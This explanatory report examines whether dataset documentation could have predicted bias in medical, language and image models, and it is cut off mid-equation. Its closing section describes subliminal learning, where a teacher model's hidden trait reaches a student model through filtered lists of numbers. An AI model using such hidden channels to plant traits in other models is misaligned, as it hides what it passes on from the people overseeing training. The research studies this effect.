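The first term on the right is the model's error at the old site. The second, ½ d, measures how different the two populations look. It is the largest difference between the sites in how often any two models of the same type would disagree about a patient, and an evaluator can estimate it from features alone. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors at the two sites that any single model of that type could achieve. It is small when one such model works well at both sites. Estimating λ requires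 correct diagnoses from the new site.

For group B, the model's error at the first hospital is 12% (six missed infections and six false alarms), and d is zero because the features match. The model's errors at the two hospitals, 12% and 30%, add up to 42%. No rule that uses only fever has a lower total, so λ is 42%. The theorem's upper limit on the error at the second hospital is therefore 54%, and the actual error is 30%. An evaluator who saw that d was zero and assumed that λ was also zero would have expected an error of 12%.

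λ is often small. A broken bone, for example, looks much the same in Boston and Madrid. But whether λ is small is a medical judgement that a table of patient characteristics cannot confirm. The theorem also concerns average error, so checking for bias requires applying it to each group separately.

### What the paperwork would have contained

Hospitals had an information sheet for the original sepsis model, which reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. A competent datasheet would have added that the records came from three health systems, that sepsis was defined by billing codes, and that onset was defined as the time a clinician acted. A reader who knew how unevenly hospitals bill for sepsis could have inferred that the accuracy figures were too high. But such a datasheet would not have pointed to a disadvantaged group. Hospitals discovered the poor accuracy after the model was in use, when they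 compared its scores with their own patients' outcomes.

For the skin model, the documents would have described American patients with a median age of 40 and reported nearly equal accuracy at every age. A careful reader in Colombia might well have worried about a model trained entirely in two US states. But that reader probably could not have predicted a gap in accuracy between age groups, because the Colombian patients were of similar age and the subgroup test had found almost no gap. A research study found it using labelled Colombian cases.

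Dataset descriptions would have given partial warning about the X-ray model that moved from Stanford to Boston. Only 10% of the Stanford images carried the label "no finding", compared with 40% in Boston, so anyone who compared the two descriptions would have expected trouble from a model that predicts that label. They would have had no reason to expect it for women in particular, who made up 41% of the Stanford images and 48% of the Boston ones. Again, only a test on labelled images from Boston showed who was affected.

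### Running a model in silence

The alternative to a comparison on paper is local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients before it influences anyone's care. The quickest way is to run the model on old records. A silent trial, which takes longer, runs the model on current patients in real time but hides the scores from the people treating them.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States.

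1. The team chose what would count as sepsis and when it would begin. They used three established definitions, one common in research, one for reporting on hospital quality and one for public-health surveillance.
2. They matched each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the previous year.
3. They left the model unchanged from March to August 2024 while it scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes and stored the results out of sight.
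4. Afterwards they applied the three definitions to the records of 198,494 encounters, and reviewed 35 patients' records to check that the software had done so correctly.
5. They compared the outcomes with the scores from before sepsis began, for the whole population and separately by sex, race, ethnicity and type of hospital. They also looked for changes in accuracy from week to week, and repeated the analysis with only the scores from before clinicians had ordered tests or antibiotics.
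6. They calculated how many cases each alert threshold would catch, and how many patients staff would have to examine. At a threshold of 9, for example, the model would catch 82% of cases by the research definition and flag 21% of all encounters.

Hiding the alerts from clinicians protects the outcome data. Clinicians who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of several definitions of sepsis. An alert can therefore cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that were already using the alerts, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated their results.

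The AUROC varied considerably with the definition chosen in the first step. It was 0.94 under the quality-reporting definition, 0.89 under the research definition and 0.85 under the surveillance definition. Under the research definition, it was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, so the trial gave no sign that the model ranked Black patients less accurately.

Label bias can still affect a silent trial. The research definition requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so cases that clinicians miss count as healthy, just as untested patients often do in other medical data.

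### How many patients a bias test needs

Silent trials also run short of cases. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity near 60% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or 369 cases. These are people who really had the disease, and for a bias test the hospital needs that many in each group. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, and the group makes up 10% of patients, the hospital has to follow 369 / (0.07 × 0.10), or about 52,700 patients. The Michigan study itself had 38,455 stays. If the rate is 2.9%, as at Mass General Brigham by the research definition, the number rises to about 127,000.

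The case counts from Dutta and colleagues show what this means even for a very large health system. The table gives margins for a true sensitivity of 60%.

| Patients' race | Cases, research definition | Margin | Cases, quality-reporting definition | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,520 | ±1.4 points | 1,842 | ±2.2 points |
| Black | 495 | ±4.3 points | 192 | ±6.9 points |
| Asian | 209 | ±6.6 points | 89 | ±10.2 points |
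| Multiracial or other | 36 | ±16 points | 10 | ±30 points |

Comparing two groups is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. A hospital would need about 738 cases in each group to measure a gap to within five points.

The Boston-area test by Tuttle and colleagues, also silent, covered 31,951 hospital stays, but only 77 of the sepsis cases were in Black patients. The model caught 59.7% of those, compared with 63.1% of cases in white patients, and the researchers describe its performance as similar across racial groups. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 15 points against them, so the study rules out a very large gap but not a troubling one. The 32-point age gap in the same data was large enough to be clear even with only 54 cases among young patients.

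A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would need more than a decade to reach 52,700 patients, and would probably have replaced the model by then. It could pool its results with other hospitals, but a pooled figure is a good guide only if the model performs similarly in all of them, which is what is in doubt. A small hospital can realistically aim to catch gross failures and to keep collecting cases after launch.

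### How many hospitals test at all

A study in *Health Affairs* led by Paige Nong analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, MedTech Dive reports. Roughly 29% of all the hospitals in the survey therefore used models and had checked them locally for bias.

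Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used one from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is roughly the reverse of what one would want, since a bought model is more likely to have been developed elsewhere. Testing was also more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a larger health system.

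Newer figures from the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025) show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Most of these hospitals evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluated most or all of them. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital that had compared a model's results for men and women once, on a few dozen cases, could honestly say it had tested for bias.

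## Dialects and annotators in language datasets

Medical labels are usually meant to record a fact about the patient, but labels in a dataset of offensive language record an annotator's opinion of someone else's words. The same word can be an insult in one community and a friendly greeting in another. Bender and Friedman designed the data statement with such differences in mind, so language datasets are the fairest test of it.

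### Tweets that annotators misread

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, although many don't use it in every context and some other people use it too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how annotators had labeled AAE tweets in two widely used datasets. The smaller dataset has 24,783 tweets, which its creators found by starting from a database of hate-speech terms. At least three crowdworkers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger dataset has about 100,000 tweets, with labels such as "hateful" and "abusive".

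Sap and colleagues didn't know who had written the tweets, so they estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or, in the larger collection, abusive (0.35). These correlations could partly reflect the search terms used to collect the tweets, which may have brought in an unusual sample of AAE tweets.

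They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the dialect program labels White-aligned English. The 46.3% may be too low, because it leaves out harmless tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive. Yet the classifier's accuracy was 94.3% on AAE tweets and 87.5% on White-aligned ones, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE speakers.

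Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company, had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in AAE, a score of 95%.

The best evidence that the labels themselves were at fault comes from an experiment that changed only the instructions for labelling the same tweets. New crowdworkers labelled 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% for the group that saw the likely race. The labels clearly depended on information that the original annotators didn't have. The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced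 and about 75% were white.

A data statement for the smaller collection would have touched on this risk in three fields. The curation rationale would have listed the hate-speech terms, some of which Black speakers use among themselves without offence. The language variety field would probably have read "English, dialects unknown", unless the makers had run the 2016 dialect program. The annotator demographic field would have described the annotators as crowdworkers about whom little was known. A linguist could have predicted from these entries that annotators would misread AAE. Most other readers would probably have seen a routine description of Twitter data, and nobody could have worked out the fivefold difference in false positives. Researchers discovered that difference by testing classifiers, when the datasets were already in wide use.

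Bender and Friedman's worked example of a data statement covers hate-speech tweets from a third collection, which Sap and colleagues also tested. The statement accurately reports more than 1,500 accounts, but according to earlier research that Sap and colleagues cite, a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A reader would have taken the total as a sign of variety. A count of accounts for each label would have corrected that impression.

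### How much annotators agree

Dataset makers can look for unreliable labels without knowing the right answers, by having two people label the same items. The share of items on which they agree is easy to misread, though, because two people who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

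Suppose two moderators read the same 100 posts and each marks 10 for removal. If they chose at random, they would both remove about 1 post and both keep about 81, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. If they agree on 82 posts, they do no better than chance and kappa is zero. If they agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.67.

Few makers of multilingual safety datasets report this number for each language. AI companies often cite such datasets as evidence that their models are safe for people who don't speak English. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked whether the data were sound in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent low, medium and high levels of resources. They treated each language in a dataset as a separate slice and recorded 31 facts about it, such as who wrote the texts and whether native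 speakers had reviewed them. They checked these facts against the methods and tables in the dataset's paper, then the online repository, then the released files. The audit covers 25 slices from 21 resources, 20 of which they count as datasets.

Only six of the 25 slices came with an agreement figure for that language. Other problems also came to light when the auditors looked at one language at a time:

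- The paper on one benchmark described 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contained 300.
- Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so good results on two of them are not independent evidence.
- One team put the same English material through the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili, with a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the team released both.
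- None of the datasets had material on self-harm or sexual content that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili.

One person judged each slice, and Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement on their own judgements. They also didn't test any models, so the audit is evidence of weak data but not of biased systems.

### A Kenyan slice in a well-documented collection

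The lowest agreement in the audit was in a collection that the auditors otherwise praise. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes this collection of 20,297 social-media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Local fact-checkers collected and labelled the passages because outsiders might miss what a post means in its own country. The labels are "derogatory", which calls for moderation but usually not removal, and "exclusionary" and "dangerous", which usually call for removal. The paper includes a full data statement.

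| | Same label from both annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 |
| Whole collection | 63.0% | 0.23 |

The two Kenyan annotators agreed on 58.1% of passages, only slightly more than the roughly 52% expected by chance (kappa = 0.13). They agreed on just 11.8% of the exclusionary passages. A moderator using these labels could therefore take down a Kenyan post or leave it up depending largely on which annotator had read it.

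The figure for the whole collection hides this. It is higher than the figures for three of the four countries and their average of 0.17, even though each country contributed 2,500 double-labelled passages, because the mix of labels varies by country. Brazil's annotators called nearly everything derogatory, so most of their agreement is attributed to chance when Brazil is measured alone. That label is less common in the pooled data, so less of the same agreement is attributed to chance there.

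The data statement covers all four countries at once and gives no agreement figures, because Bender and Friedman's nine fields don't include one for agreement. It lists both Swahili and English as languages of the collection, but only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan passages are purely in Swahili, while 2,695 are purely in English. This breakdown and the agreement figures for each country appear elsewhere in the paper, so a patient reader could have found them before training a model.

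That reader might still have been unsure how to interpret them. Maronikolakis and colleagues call Kenya's agreement acceptable, which is defensible. On another statistic, which gives partial credit for labels that are close in severity, Kenya scores 0.47 and the whole collection 0.41. The auditors contrast Kenya's kappa with 0.75 for a Hausa dataset, but the Hausa figure uses a version of kappa that assumes annotators who guess choose every label equally often. Kenya would score about 0.37 by that formula, so there is still a gap, but it is smaller than it looks.

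Onuoha and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign that the categories don't match distinctions that local people make. This has some support, since the Kenyan annotators disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large and politically powerful ethnic groups, counted as minorities, and the team had to add a category for them. With only two annotators, though, it is hard to tell whether the categories were flawed or the two people judged differently. Kappa also doesn't show which group the errors harm.

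A fitness-for-context check that looked only at language could also miss that the English passages in this collection from India and Kenya differ in their politics and targets. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a model on the Indian passages and tested it on the Kenyan ones. It scored 0 for dangerous speech, on a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, while a model trained on the Kenyan passages scored 55.

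### What a blocklist removed

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next words in huge amounts of text, most of it from the web. Nobody labels this text, but developers filter it, and what they leave out can introduce bias. One well-known example is C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from an April 2019 copy of the web. Its makers discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

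The makers published their code but not the resulting data, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put the data online both with and without the blocklist so anyone could compare them. Using the same dialect program as Sap and colleagues, they found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in AAE and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the filtered version, 97.8% of documents were White-aligned and 0.07% were in AAE.

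The blocklist was also poor at detecting obscenity. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the discarded documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

A datasheet from C4's makers could have included the blocklist, and readers might have guessed from it that the filter would remove pages about gay relationships. Some might also have suspected a problem with AAE. But finding out that the filter removed AAE documents almost seven times as often as White-aligned ones required counting the removed documents, which the finished dataset doesn't contain. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend that documentation cover the excluded text as well. Their own documentation did uncover bias in C4, but by then developers had trained major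 models on it, including Google's T5.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because the dialect program was trained on tweets and does badly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to check C4 documents that the program had identified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents that the program had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The direction of the result probably still holds, because a separate program that detects grammatical features, such as "he at home" for "he is at home", showed that the blocklist had made all of them rarer.

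Newer filters have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream white English. In the 12 open collections they examined, AAE made up at most 0.18% of documents by the program's estimate. Annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features that remained in C4 were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some of these were company advertisements that imitated the dialect. A data statement that gave an accurate share of AAE would still have missed this.

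The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes. This is weak evidence, because their agreement on that question was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02).

### Judging speakers by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models attribute worse traits to a text's author because of dialect, which is a separate harm from misreading the text. It adapts a method from the 1960s in which people listen to recordings in different languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Here, a model is given a text in AAE or Standard American English and predicts what the speaker is like, without being told the speaker's race.

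Hofmann and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In one, the standard text was a translation of the AAE text, so any difference in the model's answers had to come from the dialect. In the other, the texts also differed in meaning, as they do in real life. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5 among the models tested.

When researchers asked about Black people directly, the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent", but for speakers of AAE they produced words such as "suspicious" and "ignorant", as Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*. The models also tended to match AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Given only a sample of an imaginary defendant's speech, they convicted 68.7% of the AAE speakers and 62.1% of the others. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7%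 of AAE speakers and 22.8% of the others. No court makes decisions this way, so these figures are best read as a measure of what the models associate with AAE, not as a forecast of verdicts.

Companies often reduce racism in their models by training them to produce answers that people rate highly. This training made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but left the dialect bias almost unchanged, according to Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*. A developer who tested only with questions that named a race would have missed the dialect bias.

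More recent tests suggest that the bias persisted in the next generation of models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both dialects. The models tended to rate the AAE tweets worse. The gap grew when a model was given both tweets together, as it might be when ranking job applicants, although this wasn't consistent across other versions of Llama.

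Naming the dialects widened the gap further, whereas naming a race had produced flattering answers in the earlier study. The two results may not conflict, since a dialect's name and a race are different cues. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement often didn't carry over to side-by-side ratings. All three models date from 2024, so it is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

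T5 allows an unusually direct test of whether a data statement could have predicted the prejudice, because Dodge and colleagues documented its main training data, C4, three years before Hofmann's study appeared. They knew that AAE was scarce in C4 and that the blocklist had removed much of it, and they reasonably inferred that models would perform poorly on text from and about minorities. That inference covers how well a model handles people's language, but not the assumptions about them that Hofmann found in its output. A linguist might have expected the prejudice anyway, since many people hold it and web text reflects their attitudes. But that reasoning applies to almost any collection of web text, so it would not have helped a developer choose between two of them.

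Little information was available about the training data of most of the other models. Deas and colleagues note that outsiders cannot access the training data of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Bias can also enter after a model has learned from web text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, often give higher scores to mainstream white English than to AAE. A statement about the web text would not cover the people whose preferences were used to train the reward model.

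A test with paired texts revealed the prejudice in models that were already in public use. The test requires no access to training data. Other researchers had published the pairs of tweets in 2020, so the developers of GPT-4 could have run the test before release.

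## Web-scale image data and data written by other models

Documentation can cover only what somebody has found in the data, and most of the large datasets discussed so far were secret or only partly examined. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, allows a fairer test. Developers have trained well-known image models on it and its successors. In 2025 researchers labelled almost every person visible in it and measured how much of the models' bias those labels could predict.

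### What LAION told its users

LAION, a non-profit organisation, released the collection in August 2021. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe gathering images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with their alt text, which pages supply for people who can't see the images. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match, to discard poorly matched pairs. Their paper gives the number of pairs, the image sizes and the share of images unsuitable for work (under 1%), but no information about who appears in them. The release notice, Schuhmann's *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (2021), however, warned that the collection was "non-curated" and not meant for production.

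Within two months, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported a search of the captions that found the word "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, in 34,516 of them. In 34.1% of those pairs, the caption or web address also contained a term such as "porn" or "sex". The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". The list of terms was crude (it included "hot" and "adult"), but LAION's automatic flag looks worse. Of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with such terms, it marked 164 as unsuitable and rated 9,327 as unlikely to be unsuitable. These results could hold even if the overall figure of under 1% were correct, because the "Desi" pairs are less than 0.01% of the collection.

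LAION's documentation for the successor, *LAION-5B*, includes a full datasheet in the format that Gebru and colleagues proposed. It states that the dataset has no markers for subpopulations. Its answer to the question about unfair treatment warns that the data mirror society's biases, such as the correlation between gender and jobs, and advises against using the data for decisions about people. It also tells developers not to put any model trained on the uncurated data into production and cites the audit by Birhane and colleagues.

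A reader of that datasheet could have predicted that an image generator trained on LAION-5B would tend to show men in some jobs and women in others, though not which jobs or how strongly. This is a better result for documentation than most in this report, but the same warning would apply to any large web dataset, and it had little effect. In 2022, Stability AI, one of the dataset's sponsors, publicly released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on the English part of LAION-5B. Researchers then found the stereotypes by generating pictures.

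Collecting more data did not reduce the problem. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used hate-speech software to check samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. Hateful, targeted or aggressive captions were rare in both, but nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset, possibly because LAION had lowered the match score an image-caption pair needed for inclusion from 0.3 to 0.28. Models trained on the two datasets differed much more. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested models by having them label photographs of faces from options such as "human being" and "criminal". A model trained on LAION-400M chose "criminal" for 21.2% of Black women, and one trained on the larger dataset did so for 41.3%. Someone who knew only that hateful captions had risen by 12% could not have predicted that this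 rate would nearly double.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 and released a new version in 2024 after removing links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, but the mix of people stayed uneven. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) found that men and white people predominated in a sample of 79,902 faces from the new version. The exact figures depended on the software, with one program putting the male share at 57% to 61% and another at over 70%. The two programs also gave conflicting results on whether Black women were over- or underrepresented.

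### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the whole collection instead of a sample, as far as it still existed.

1. They used a copy from September 2022, when 375.7 million of the pairs (90.7%) were still online.
2. A detection program drew a box around each person, 276.8 million boxes in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because labels of sex became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
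3. Three models that can interpret images labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes on which the models mostly agreed, and used them to train and test a faster classifier.
4. For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with seven groups. The same three models labelled 7 million of the people in those images, and the researchers built a second classifier from cases where all three agreed with the search term.
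5. The two classifiers then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

The sex classifier was right on 97.2% of its test images and the race classifier on 87.4%, but other models had already agreed on these images, so they were probably easier than average. A better check used 648 images that two people labelled independently. On race, agreement between the two people had a kappa of 0.654, and agreement between the people and the classifier was almost the same, at 0.638. The labels are still a matter of opinion, and people often disagreed about who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern. They never confused men with women, though they sometimes called a person's sex unclear when the classifier had guessed it from clothing.

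With 200 million boxes, random mistakes largely cancel out, but systematic ones do not. If the race classifier learned to recognise Middle Eastern people partly from headscarves or desert scenery, it would identify them more easily in news photographs than in family snapshots. That could exaggerate their association with the topics that news photographs cover.

### Who appears beside words for crime

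About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with those in the whole dataset. They also used software to score the sentiment of each caption, leaving out the neutral ones.

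| Group, as perceived | Presence beside crime words, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people thus appeared beside crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. Their captions were also negative 40% of the time, the highest rate of any group. Men's captions were negative more often than women's (33% versus 21%).

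When a caption contains a crime word, the person shown may be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a criminal. The count does not separate these cases, but a model that learns which words go with which faces may not separate them well either, so the count is still a reasonable warning.

The table of group sizes that a datasheet asks for would have shown that Middle Eastern people were rare in the data, but it would not have contained this warning. A reader might then have recommended adding more pictures of them. If those pictures came from the same kinds of web page, the association with crime could have become stronger.

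### How well the data predict the models

Girrbach and colleagues connected the data with the models using words for roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated x, the share that showed women. They then measured y, the model's bias for that word.

For Stable Diffusion, y was the share of women in 100 images generated from a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor". CLIP scores matches and does not generate pictures, so they measured how much better the word matched pictures of women than pictures of men:

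y = (average match with women − average match with men) / standard deviation of all the matches

With one point for each word, they fitted a straight line, ŷ = a + bx, and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. R² is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which set of pictures supplied the men and women. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60% to 70% of gender bias. A second list of words, with more general terms, gave a weaker fit.

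This is impressive for such a simple count, but it does not mean the data caused 60% to 70% of the stereotyped pictures. R² measures how well the data predict differences between words. At an R² of 0.64, the typical error in predicting a single word is √(1 − 0.64), or 60% of the original spread. A reader with complete counts could therefore rank jobs from most male to most female fairly well and still be badly wrong about a particular job.

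R² is also unaffected if the model exaggerates every imbalance by the same factor. Suppose women make up 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the training images for four jobs, and 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the generated images. The four points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, although the model is much more biased than its data. The researchers could estimate a and b, which describe the exaggeration, only because the models already existed. A developer who wanted a forecast before training would have to take these values from an earlier model, and they might not apply to the new one.

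Several things could explain the remaining 30% to 40%. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so the shape of the line explains little. Indirect associations may matter more. If "welder" often appears in captions near "workshop", and "workshop" goes with pictures of men, a model may connect welders with men even where the pictures of welders are balanced. Some of the remainder is probably measurement error, since 100 generated images give only a rough estimate of the share and the labels are imperfect. The counts also came from a related dataset, not the parts of LAION-5B that the two versions of Stable Diffusion learned from.

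The 60% to 70% figure may partly reflect coincidence, because nobody retrained the models on altered data to see whether the bias changed. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not white, so researchers could not predict racial bias even with complete labels.

### Whether models exaggerate their data

Researchers disagree about how far image generators amplify bias, meaning that their output is more lopsided than their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. For each one they compared G, the percentage of women in the generated images, with T, the percentage of women in training images whose captions named the occupation:

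amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, so the distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15. Across all the occupations and four prompts, the average increase was 12.57 points.

Much of this amplification came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. The prompts left out the person's sex, but 59.5% of the captions mentioned it, and people mention it more often when it is unexpected. Among mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated their sex, compared with 30% of those for men. Suppose a dataset has 25 female and 75 male mechanics. Without the captions that state a sex, about 8 women and 53 men remain, so the share of women falls from 25% to 13%. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that reproduces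 their proportions will appear to amplify bias when compared with the full dataset. For engineers, women made up 10% of both the generated images and the training images whose captions did not mention sex.

The average shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
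| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used word for word as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look slightly less biased than it is, because most of those captions specify which sex to draw. For captions that don't, the figure was 2.05. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the bias changed direction between the data and the output. They point out that Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data are not public, so bias could have entered there too.

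*Fair Diffusion* (2023) reports a less consistent relationship between bias in the data and bias in the generated images. The images were more biased than the data for some occupations, equally biased for coaches and less biased for designers. For about 5% of occupations, including teachers, the images showed gender bias even though the data had almost none, so checking the data would not have revealed the problem.

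One way to settle the matter is to train generators without text, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using labelled images of celebrity faces and clothes. For clear-cut features, the average difference between the data and the output was as low as 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For features that vary by degrees, it was at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these larger gaps partly to the classifier that labelled the images, because when many images lie near its cutoff, slight changes move many of them across it.

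The evidence therefore suggests that image generators mostly reproduce the associations in their data, at least for gender and occupation. A user who types "engineer" may still get nine men out of ten. A useful count has to cover the training captions that resemble what users will type, which makes it a kind of fitness-for-context check. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change which gender appears most often. Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" but mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

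Some of the bias depends on choices that no description of the data could include. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and varied only the settings of the procedure that turns random noise into a picture. Changing these settings, which developers usually choose for speed and image quality, could raise or lower the bias.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

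Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, often called synthetic data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such data can pass on a trait without any visible trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answers were cats more often than before the training.

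The original explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Suppose further training has moved the teacher's weights away from that starting point by a small vector d. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

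dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

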